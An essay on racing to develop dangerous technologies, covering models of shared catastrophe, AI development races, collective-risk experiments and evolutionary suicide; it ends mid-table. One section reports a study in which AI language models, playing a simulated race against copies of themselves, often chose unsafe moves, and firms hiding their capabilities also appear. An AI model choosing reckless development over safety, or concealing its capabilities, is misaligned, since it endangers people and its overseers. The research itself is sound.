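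If the first nuclear test, in July 1945, had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed everyone, including people in countries that had shown restraint. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had worried before the test that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them examined the question and judged ignition very unlikely. In their report, dated the year after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere.

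The same technology can cause both kinds of disaster. Criminals have stolen cyberweapons developed by the American government and used them against people around the world, including Americans. A single value of q therefore averages over very different accidents, and the rare ones that hit everyone may matter more than all the others.

### One threshold for everyone

The fear of igniting the atmosphere is also the starting point for a model of rivals who know that one mistake would destroy them all. The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, supposes that each of N players develops a version of the same technology and chooses how far to push it. Call this level x. A higher x means less restraint and a stronger technology. The danger begins at some threshold, but nobody knows where it is. If any player's x reaches it, a catastrophe strikes and every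 player loses one unit. If nobody reaches it, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α measures how decisive a technological lead is. If α is close to zero, the winner is almost random, and if it is very large, the strongest player nearly always wins. Players may value the prize differently. A value π of 0.1 means that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from the catastrophe.

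A player who is more cautious than one of her rivals makes nobody safer, because the risk depends only on the highest x anyone has chosen, and she lowers her own chance of winning. She does better to relax her restrictions until she matches the least restrained player. In any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, even if some want the prize much more than others.

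A common level holds only if no player wants to exceed it. A player who exceeds it raises the risk for everyone, including herself, so she will do it only if the better chance of winning is worth the added risk to her. The most reckless player is the one who values the prize most, and she is the most tempted. If she doesn't want to exceed a level, nobody does, so her preferences alone decide which levels hold.

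Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by holding back alone. More restrained levels may be equilibria too. Polborn cites Jack Hirshleifer's older argument that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that if they move one after another, only the best one remains.

More rivals can make that best equilibrium safer. In Polborn's worked example the risk rises in proportion to x, and if some restraint holds at all, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which it does is

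1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where π is the most reckless player's value for the prize. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the probability is 6.7 per cent for two players and 2.6 per cent for ten. With α at 30, it is 42 per cent for two and 21 per cent for ten. In a crowded contest, a small step beyond the others is less likely to decide who wins, while the player who takes it loses just as much from the catastrophe however many die with her. Polborn proves that two rivals are the worst case whenever the most reckless player values the prize no more than she fears the catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than two, since it has nobody to beat.

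If the contest is decisive enough, no number of rivals preserves restraint. For any prize with a positive value, every player abandons restraint completely once α is high enough.

In this model, selection also cannot favor prudent actors over reckless ones, because fear of losing makes them all behave alike. Their behavior may differ somewhat if pushing the technology further costs money as well as reducing safety. In that version, players with considerably less to gain from winning may stay more cautious than the rest.

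### More people able to end everything

Additional rivals do little harm in Polborn's model because they all face the same unknown fact. If a bomb of a given size cannot ignite the atmosphere, ten countries can each explode one without igniting it. By contrast, each new laboratory adds its own chance of a leak or a deliberate attack.

Sotos's model is about risks of this second kind. It has two parameters. E is the number of individuals, groups or states that could end a civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, whether on purpose or by mistake. They act independently and the first to trigger a catastrophe ends the civilization, so its chance of lasting y years is

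(1 − P)^(Ey).

A civilization's median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If ten times as many people gain the power to end it and each is as careful as before, the median lifetime falls to a tenth of what it was.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E, the number of people able to end civilization, at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of at least a thousand years, each leader's chance of ending it must be no more than 0.035 per cent per year. If a million people had such power, the median would be only about 700 years even if each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

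To estimate how large E might become, Sotos counted the people who had written scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. If each of the 180,000 could end civilization and had a one in ten million chance per year of doing so, civilization's median lifetime would be about 39 years. Writing such papers takes much less ability than building a civilization-ending germ, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. His count measures how many people might quickly learn to use a dangerous discovery if someone made one.

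The value of P is a guess, and the model's forecasts are no more reliable than that guess. The model also holds both parameters constant, although people might become more careful after a near miss. Better defences would lower E. Sotos replies that a defence must be in use before an attack spreads, and that countering one type of attack may leave many others possible.

He builds on an earlier model by J. Cooper, in which each attack kills about half the population. Cooper started with ten billion people, growing by 2 per cent a year, and gave each person a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a lethal agent. That implies about a thousand attacks a year at first, yet extinction took 8,000 years on average. A smaller population has fewer potential attackers, which gives it time to recover between attacks. Shared catastrophes that cripple a population without wiping it out can therefore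 be partly self-limiting, even though the survivors are no more careful than the people who died.

When individuals differ, the most dangerous ones account for most of the total risk. Adding one person with a 1 per cent yearly chance of triggering a catastrophe to the million careful people cuts the civilization's median lifetime from about 700 years to about 63. The million cannot protect themselves by being more careful, and selection does not reward their care, because the catastrophe kills them too.

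Selection could still act between civilizations on different planets, as in Sagan's version of the argument, but it would not favor prudent people or states within a civilization.

### Only one planet

Biologists sometimes explain restraint that disadvantages the individual by selection between groups, in which a group whose members hold back may outlast or outgrow one whose members do not. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that this process has shaped human culture for a very long time, mostly favouring larger groups that exploit their environment more heavily. It can also favour conservation, but in existing models only when each group controls its own resources. If a village overfishes a lake that nobody else uses, the village goes hungry and its better-managed neighbours gain an advantage over it.

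Planetary harm falls on everyone, not only on those who cause it. A country that burns more fuel keeps the energy but shares the climate damage with every other country. Selection between groups could produce institutions that protect a whole planet only if there were many societies, each in control of its own planet, but as Waring and colleagues write, "we have only one patch."

They also describe a change that amounts to a rise in q. For most of human evolution, groups were small and scattered, and none could alter the global environment. Since the industrial revolution, a single society has been able to affect all the others. Their examples are climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and nuclear weapons. If so, selection for restraint weakened just as technology became powerful enough to make restraint necessary.

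Waring and colleagues doubt that sequential selection can make up for the lack of competing planets, even though it needs only a single system that can rebuild after each breakdown. Reorganizing a planet takes a long time, and meanwhile selection continues among the groups on it, which change much faster and gain from exploiting what they share. Even selection among states may be too slow. There are about 200 states, and they typically last roughly 250 years, so fewer than one disappears in an average year.

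As evidence that selection currently favours pollution, Waring and colleagues show that countries with higher carbon emissions per person score higher on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and education, and that companies with larger revenues emit more. This evidence is weak because a high score does not show that a country will outlast others or that others will copy it, and the correlation does not show that heavy emitters have replaced light ones. Waring and colleagues call their theory untested and advise against basing policy on it alone. Their argument about the number of planets doesn't depend on these data, because it follows from what selection between groups requires.

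Restraint can also arise without competition between planets. For example, states agreed to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol. Waring and colleagues concede that the models they rely on leave out foresight, and that people may therefore solve shared problems more readily than those models predict.

### Restraint through foresight

Selection favours an actor only if it ends up better off than others. But someone who foresees a disaster can compare her own future with and without it, so she has a reason to prevent it even if doing so also saves her rivals.

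Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether people act on such a reason. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability that they knew in advance. When that probability was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did.

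The students' choices broadly fit their incentives. A student who paid an equal share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left to keep. With a 90 per cent chance of loss, a student who paid nothing and whose group failed could expect to keep only €4, so paying was clearly better if it secured the target. With a 10 per cent chance of loss she could expect to keep €36, so the target was not worth reaching. The large shared risk did produce restraint, but half the groups facing it still failed, even though success would have left every member much better off.

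*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The improvement came from people already inclined to contribute, who kept contributing after the group had fallen behind. Determined free riders did not change their behavior. That may be enough in a game where enough contributors can make up for a few free riders, but a single reckless actor can trigger a shared catastrophe however many others hold back.

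Milinski's students also knew exactly how much they needed to raise, which matters. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action to avoid it virtually certain, even when players were uncertain how bad the consequences would be. When players were uncertain where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. Polborn's players don't know where the threshold is, and developers of a new technology usually don't either.

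Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, modelled a similar dilemma in a population whose members play in small groups and copy whoever is doing well. Cooperators give up part of what they have, and if a group has too few of them, all its members risk losing whatever they have left. Cooperation dies out without this risk. If the risk is high enough, cooperation can persist once enough people cooperate, and in a small population where people sometimes make mistakes, most of them cooperate most of the time.

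This result gives little reason to expect restraint against a planetary disaster, though people who think about climate change often find it encouraging. In the model, harm is local to each group and shared by its members, which is the situation where Waring and colleagues also expect selection to work. A cooperator always does worse than a free rider in the same group, but cooperation spreads because cooperators more often belong to groups that avoid disaster. Cooperation weakens as groups get larger, so Santos and Pacheco recommend several local agreements over one global summit. Their players also imitate success and do not look ahead, so the model is not really about foresight.

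In two recent models, firms do look ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms face a common disaster, which becomes more likely as the gap widens. The firms race when the risk is low, slow down to keep pace with safety research when it is high, and may do either at intermediate levels. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities.

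*Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows why a high risk may not be enough to make firms stop. In one version of its model, going past a certain point creates a danger that remains even after every firm has stopped. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in the danger, so firms have no reason to stop if the danger is severe but no longer rising. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage makes the race last longer, because it lowers the value of the future that a firm would protect by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high risk restrains firms because they can reduce the danger by waiting for safety research to catch up. *Racing to Ruin* also finds that if firms doubt that their rivals are rational, a race to ruin may be possible in every equilibrium.

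The physicists of the Second World War had to judge a shared risk without any experience of it. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, claimed in his memoirs that a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. If these recollections are accurate, the danger made both sides hesitate, even though each badly wanted to win the war.

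Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls this precision "pure fantasy". Either the atmosphere could burn or it could not, so the uncertainty was whether the physicists had used the right theory. He suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate. Bomb designers did sometimes get the theory wrong. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had treated lithium-7, one of the isotopes in its fuel, as nearly inert, even though they had years of test results that nobody had in 1945.

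## Which comes first, self-inflicted catastrophe or decisive advantage

The claim that reckless actors remove themselves holds only if catastrophe strikes them before they gain a decisive strategic advantage. Which is more likely to come first depends on how h, the yearly chance of catastrophe, compares with a, the yearly rate at which a reckless actor gains that advantage.

### Two clocks

Imagine two clocks running for each reckless actor. One rings when the actor reaches a decisive advantage, the other when it causes its own ruin. If both rates are constant, the chance that the advantage comes first is

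a / (a + h).

In any short interval, the probabilities of decisive advantage and self-inflicted catastrophe are in the ratio a to h, and that ratio stays constant. If a is 1 per cent a year and h is 9 per cent, the actor succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The first of the two events happens after ten years on average. The actors that succeed also take ten years on average, rather than the century that a rate of 1 per cent a year might suggest, because most of those that would have needed longer ruin themselves first.

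Even if each reckless actor has only a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one is likely to succeed when many race independently and their catastrophes harm nobody else. With ten actors, the chance that all fail is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so at least one succeeds 65 per cent of the time. If any catastrophe ends the race for everyone, only the first success or catastrophe matters, and the chance that a reckless actor wins is still 10 per cent, however many take part.

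Between these extremes, only a fraction q of catastrophes is shared. The chance that the next event is a local catastrophe, which removes one actor and leaves the others racing, is r = (1 − q)h/(a + h). With N reckless actors, the chance that one of them wins is

[a / (a + h)] × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r).

The table gives the results for ten actors at the same rates.

| Shared fraction (q) | A reckless actor wins | A shared catastrophe comes first | All ten ruin themselves and the prudent remain |
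|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0 |

Only the outcome in the last column is good for the prudent, and its probability never exceeds 35 per cent, even though each reckless actor is nine times as likely to ruin itself as to win. If all catastrophes are local, h would have to be about 94 times a for the prudent to have a 90 per cent chance of outlasting ten reckless actors, compared with nine times a for the same chance of outlasting one.

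### Rates that change, and prudent winners

A more powerful actor may be closer to victory and also have more dangerous technology. If a and h rise in proportion, the chance of winning stays the same and the outcome arrives sooner. If only h rises, the chance of winning depends on when it rises. A danger that appears only at great power gives a reckless actor a fairly safe period in which to win. Suppose a stays at 1 per cent a year while h is 1 per cent for the first 20 years and 20 per cent afterwards. The actor then wins about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if the two hazard levels come in the opposite order.

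The danger also continues after victory. A winner that keeps using the technology at a hazard of 9 per cent a year lasts another 11 years on average. Its former rivals may recover if they survive both its victory and its catastrophe. But a catastrophe that destroys an actor controlling most of the world will probably destroy much of the world too.

If a is constant, a breakthrough could also come in the first year, but many projects need a minimum amount of work. If a decisive advantage takes exactly T years to build, the probability that the actor survives to complete it is e^(−hT). At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, that is 41 per cent for a ten-year project and about one in 8,000 for a hundred-year one. The argument that reckless actors remove themselves is therefore much stronger for slow projects than for projects that could succeed early by luck.

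Prudent actors may win too. Suppose one prudent actor gains a decisive advantage at half the reckless actor's rate, 0.5 per cent a year, and has no risk of ruining itself. If catastrophes are local, the reckless actor wins only 9.5 per cent of the time, and the prudent one, which can wait, wins the rest. If catastrophes are shared, the prudent actor cannot outlast the reckless one. It wins 5 per cent of the time, and both are ruined 86 per cent of the time. With local catastrophes, adding ten prudent actors at this slower rate would cut the chance that one of ten reckless rivals wins from 65 to 47 per cent.

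### A race in which players copy success

So far we have assumed that each actor's attitude to risk is fixed. But a prudent actor that sees a reckless one succeed may imitate it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this process in a race to develop a powerful form of AI, though the mathematics is not specific to AI.

Two developers race to complete W steps. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and they share it if they finish together. A safe developer pays a cost, c, for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips the precautions and their cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In every round, the two split an income, b, from intermediate products in proportion to their speeds. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

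Many such races take place in a population of, for example, 100 players. From time to time, a player compares its average earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the player is to copy the other's strategy. Players occasionally try a different strategy at random. Players are never eliminated, so selection works through imitation, and whether a strategy spreads depends on its average earnings.

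In a short race, where the prize matters far more than the income along the way, the average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

If everyone is safe, each player earns 1/2, and if everyone is unsafe, each earns s(1 − p)/2. Everyone is therefore better off safe when

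p > 1 − 1/s.

To find which strategy imitation favours, Han and colleagues ask which is likelier to take over a population of the other. In a large population, this is the strategy that earns more when half its rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Safety passes this test if 1/2 + 0 is greater than s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers do better if all of them are safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent, but selection favours safety only above 78 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, developers earn 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.3 each if all are unsafe. But a lone unsafe developer earns 0.6 when the others are safe, and a lone safe developer earns nothing when the others are unsafe. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the others do, and the population moves towards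 everyone being unsafe, even though this leaves them all worse off.

Even above 78 per cent, a lone safe player among unsafe ones gets no prize. Safety spreads only once there are enough safe players to race one another, so a population that begins unsafe may stay unsafe for a long time. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that everyone gains from unsafe development and that enforcing safety would do harm.

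### What the thresholds assume

The 33 per cent threshold exists because the model measures earnings per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, and this measure counts the time saved as a gain, which is reasonable if they can go on to another race. In a single decisive contest, it makes more sense to measure earnings per race. Everyone is then better off if all developers are safe, at any risk above zero, but selection favours safety only when p exceeds two thirds, regardless of speed.

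A second assumption puts safe developers at a disadvantage, because they never win the prize against an unsafe rival, even if a disaster takes that rival out of the race. If reckless actors really remove themselves, their prudent rivals should be able to carry on and collect the prize. If a safe developer does collect it whenever its unsafe rival fails, its payoff against that rival rises from 0 to p, and at a speed of 1.5 the risk above which selection favours safety falls from 78 to 54 per cent.

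The model also fixes p for the whole race, so a race of a million steps is no more dangerous than one of a hundred. With a constant yearly hazard, the risk would grow with the race's length. If an unsafe developer needs T years to finish, p equals 1 − e^(−hT), and the two conditions become

hT > ln s and hT > ln(3s).

At a hazard of 9 per cent a year and a speed of 1.5, everyone is better off being safe if an unsafe developer would need more than 4.5 years to finish. Selection favours safety only if that developer would need more than about 17 years. Between 4.5 and about 17 years, recklessness spreads even though it makes everyone worse off.

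### Long races

In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about their income in each round. With Han and colleagues' values of b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before any disaster. Everyone is then better off being safe only if p exceeds 50 per cent.

In the model, long races can produce too much caution. One reason is a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. It doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because a player who responds after the first round has already fallen behind and lost the prize. In a long race, the delay does almost no harm, and selection favours the conditional strategy over unsafe play whenever p is above 25 per cent. When p is between 25 and 50 per cent, players therefore become more cautious than is good for them.

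This part of the result depends on an assumption that favours the conditional player. When that player meets an unsafe rival, it is itself unsafe in every round after the first, but the payoff formula leaves out its risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, and the excess caution would disappear.

Detection gives developers a stronger reason to be safe. Customers may discover that a product is unsafe and reject it, so its developer earns nothing that round and a safe rival takes all the income. If unsafe developers have a 50 per cent chance of being found out in each round, selection favours developers who are always safe, even when there is no risk of disaster. Developers would still be better off if they were all unsafe, as long as the risk of disaster, p, stayed below 33 per cent.

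In this model, reckless players lose long races because rivals have time to retaliate and customers have time to discover their recklessness. Neither pressure requires anyone to be ruined, so the result is not evidence that accumulated risk eventually defeats reckless players.

### More racers and shared disasters

Adding racers makes safety harder to sustain in a short race. With N developers, everyone is still better off safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but selection favours safety only when

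p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At a speed of 1.5, that threshold is 78 per cent for two racers, 94 per cent for five and 98 per cent for ten. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. Polborn reached the opposite conclusion about group size, but in his model a catastrophe hits everyone.

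Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm the unsafe player's rivals, so that a safe player loses a fraction of its earnings whenever its rival has a disaster. In short races, this added harm doesn't make recklessness more successful, because a safe player facing an unsafe rival would not have won the prize anyway and so has almost nothing to lose.

In long races a safe player does have income to lose, and sharing the harm lets unsafe play spread at higher levels of risk. In the example without detection, when the loss is fully shared, the conditional strategy succeeds only if p exceeds 50 per cent, which is also the threshold above which everyone is better off if all play safe. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because it removes the excess caution. Sharing the harm does not move that threshold, because it comes from comparing a population where everyone is safe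 with one where nobody is, and neither includes a safe player who could suffer from an unsafe rival's disaster.

These results cover only disasters that wipe out players' winnings. A safe developer that lost the race would still be alive and have its factories and staff. If a catastrophe took those away too, everyone would be better off being safe even at lower levels of risk, but this would not restore the advantage of being safe.

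The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks where players compete only with their neighbours. Arranging the players on a grid, with four or eight neighbours each, made almost no difference. Unsafe play became much less common on networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population through a few participants. The simulations don't establish whether real rivals copy the best-connected among them, and they left out conditional players.

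### When the winner's safety decides everyone's fate

In an earlier and better-known model, a catastrophe hits every team equally. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each of n teams has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 70 per cent chance that all the teams lose everything, including those that chose full safety.

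A team's enmity, e, measures how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. At e = 1, the two are equally bad to the team, and at e = 0, it doesn't care who wins.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose it is ahead of the second team by L and chooses safety level S. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below S − L, which gives it an expected payoff of about S − L. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)S. It will therefore cut its safety to overtake unless S is at most L/e, so the leader chooses L/e, or full safety if L is greater than e.

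Close races are thus the most dangerous, and adding teams makes races closer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average probability of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 83 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten. If enmity is 0.5, the probability is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that telling teams more about their positions in the race can raise the risk.

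In this model, disaster can strike only once a team has won, and it then strikes everyone, so a reckless team cannot eliminate itself before winning. Prudent teams benefit from their caution only if it changes which team wins or how safely it wins.

Making victory less decisive reduces the danger. Bova and colleagues analyse an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity agree that the winner will donate half its profits to causes whose benefit each team values midway between winning and disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.67, and the average probability of disaster falls from 67 to 52 per cent. Firms have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. The agreement is hard to enforce, however, because a firm with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore it.

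### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race similar to the one that Han and colleagues modelled. In the experiment, 340 people recruited online completed the race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

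A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of moves that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Losers did not face this risk and kept what they had earned in each round. The table shows the average total earnings, in points, of players who stick to one kind of move for an average race of nine rounds.

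| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, 56 per cent of moves were unsafe at each risk level. Participants' choices among gambles before the race did not predict who would play unsafely.

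The structure of the game may explain part of the first result. A player who makes one unsafe move in nine against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even at the highest risk level, that player has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Only players who are never safe face the maximum risk, and most players were unsafe just some of the time.

The experimenters added the 10 per cent level after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. At that level 64 per cent of moves were unsafe, significantly more than at the other two. The three levels ran on different dates with different mixes of people, which weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at the lowest level and 23 per cent at the middle one. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically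 significant.

The findings about rivalry all come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters chose after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rivals' moves. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, and the effect was strong in every version. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

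The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is much less secure. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that ignored how position interacts with recent moves, the estimated effect was weak and in the opposite direction.

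If the response to rivals is real, it weakens the premise that differences in recklessness last. A prudent actor facing a reckless one may become reckless before its rival has had time to ruin itself. But the stakes were only a few pounds and nobody was eliminated after a setback, so the experiment shows how rivals might influence one another but not which would survive.

Fernández Domingos and Han then compared the players with a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. With strong selection, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, and almost none at 90 per cent, where the conditional strategy takes over. A conditional player that meets an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and collects the higher payments for unsafe moves, but because it never wins, it never faces a setback. Real players showed no such sudden change, and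 the model came close to their behaviour only when selection was weak and simulated players often experimented at random.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported on seven AI language models that played the same game, each against a copy of itself. It compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Rates for the three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

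Models with similar rates could play differently, and no model matched the variety of the human players. A program that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Unlike the human players, Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to the level of risk, almost always making the unsafe choice at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

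It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it could update the state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases and calculate an expected payoff in only 17 per cent. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game was the same.

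In pilot races with three, four and five players, adding rivals did not clearly increase recklessness. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16, 27 and 22 per cent respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these races do not properly test Han and colleagues' prediction. Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory.

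Changing the description of the company's executive in the models' instructions from very cautious to very willing to take risks had the largest effect, raising the rate of unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. An AI system's recklessness in such a race may therefore last only as long as its instructions stay the same, and a competitor that feels it is losing can quickly rewrite them.

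## Species that evolve toward their own extinction

In Han and colleagues' model of a race, recklessness could spread by imitation even when it left everyone worse off, but no player left the game permanently. In living populations, natural selection within a population can similarly favour a trait that drives the whole population extinct. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide.

A species can evolve toward its own extinction, although Darwin thought this impossible and wrote that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Selection depends only on how individuals do compared with others alive at the same time, so a trait that helps its bearers outcompete their neighbours will spread even if the population cannot survive once every member has it.

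### Harvesting a resource until it collapses

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, work through a model of consumers that live on one shared resource. N is the density of the resource, C is the density of the consumers, and s is how intensively each consumer harvests. With the values they chose, the growth rates per individual are

resource: 18N/(1 + N) − 1 − 8N − sC

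consumers: 0.9sN − 0.1 − 6C

The first term is the resource's birth rate, which falls towards zero as the resource becomes scarce. The next two terms are its natural deaths, and the last is the harvest. Consumers turn what they harvest into offspring, and they die faster when they are crowded.

Without harvesting, the resource settles at a density of 1. If it falls below 0.125, its deaths exceed its births and it dies out even without further harvesting. This is an Allee effect, in which a population shrinks once it is below some minimum density, for example because individuals cannot find mates. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* (2013) describes one in laboratory yeast whose cells help one another to feed. Populations made up entirely of cooperators quickly collapsed or reached a stable size, depending on their starting size.

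Suppose every consumer in the model harvests at an intensity of 4 and gets just enough food to replace itself. A mutant that harvests at 4.4 faces the same food supply and crowding but gets 10 per cent more food, so while it is rare its descendants multiply at a rate of about 0.16 per unit of time. In general, a mutant's growth rate differs from its neighbours' by 0.9N times the difference in harvesting intensity. As long as any of the resource is left, consumers that harvest more than their neighbours therefore make up a growing share of the population.

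The table shows where the two populations settle when all consumers harvest equally.

| Harvesting intensity (s) | Resource density | Consumer density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| above 4.283 | 0 | 0 |

Consumers are most numerous when they harvest at an intensity of about 3. Selection pushes the intensity past that point, because no individual gains by stopping there, and the number of consumers then falls. At 4.283, the resource still has 29 per cent of its natural density, and the consumers are at about 60 per cent of their peak. With slightly more harvesting, the resource can no longer replace what is taken, and both populations die out. The mutants that harvest at 4.4 therefore destroy the population they take over, including any remaining consumers that harvest at 4, which could have lived on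 the resource indefinitely by themselves.

### Why the collapse has to be sudden

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) starts from an earlier finding that evolutionary suicide requires a sudden transition to extinction, in which the population drops from a viable density straight to zero as the trait changes. If the population declines smoothly towards zero, selection stops favouring the trait before the population dies out.

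Suppose animals each spend some effort x fighting their neighbours for food. At density n, their growth rate is 1 − n − x, so the population settles at a density of 1 − x. If one animal fights slightly harder than the rest, each unit of extra effort lowers its own growth rate by 1 but raises it by 4n through the food it takes, because it can take more when it has more neighbours. The net benefit per unit is 4n − 1, which is positive only while n is above 0.25. Fighting therefore increases until the population has fallen to a quarter of its original size, when there are too few neighbours to take food from for harder fighting to bring a net benefit.

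Changing the animals' growth rate to 4n(1 − n) − x gives them an Allee effect, while the costs and gains of fighting stay the same.

| Fighting effort (x) | Density without an Allee effect | Density with an Allee effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
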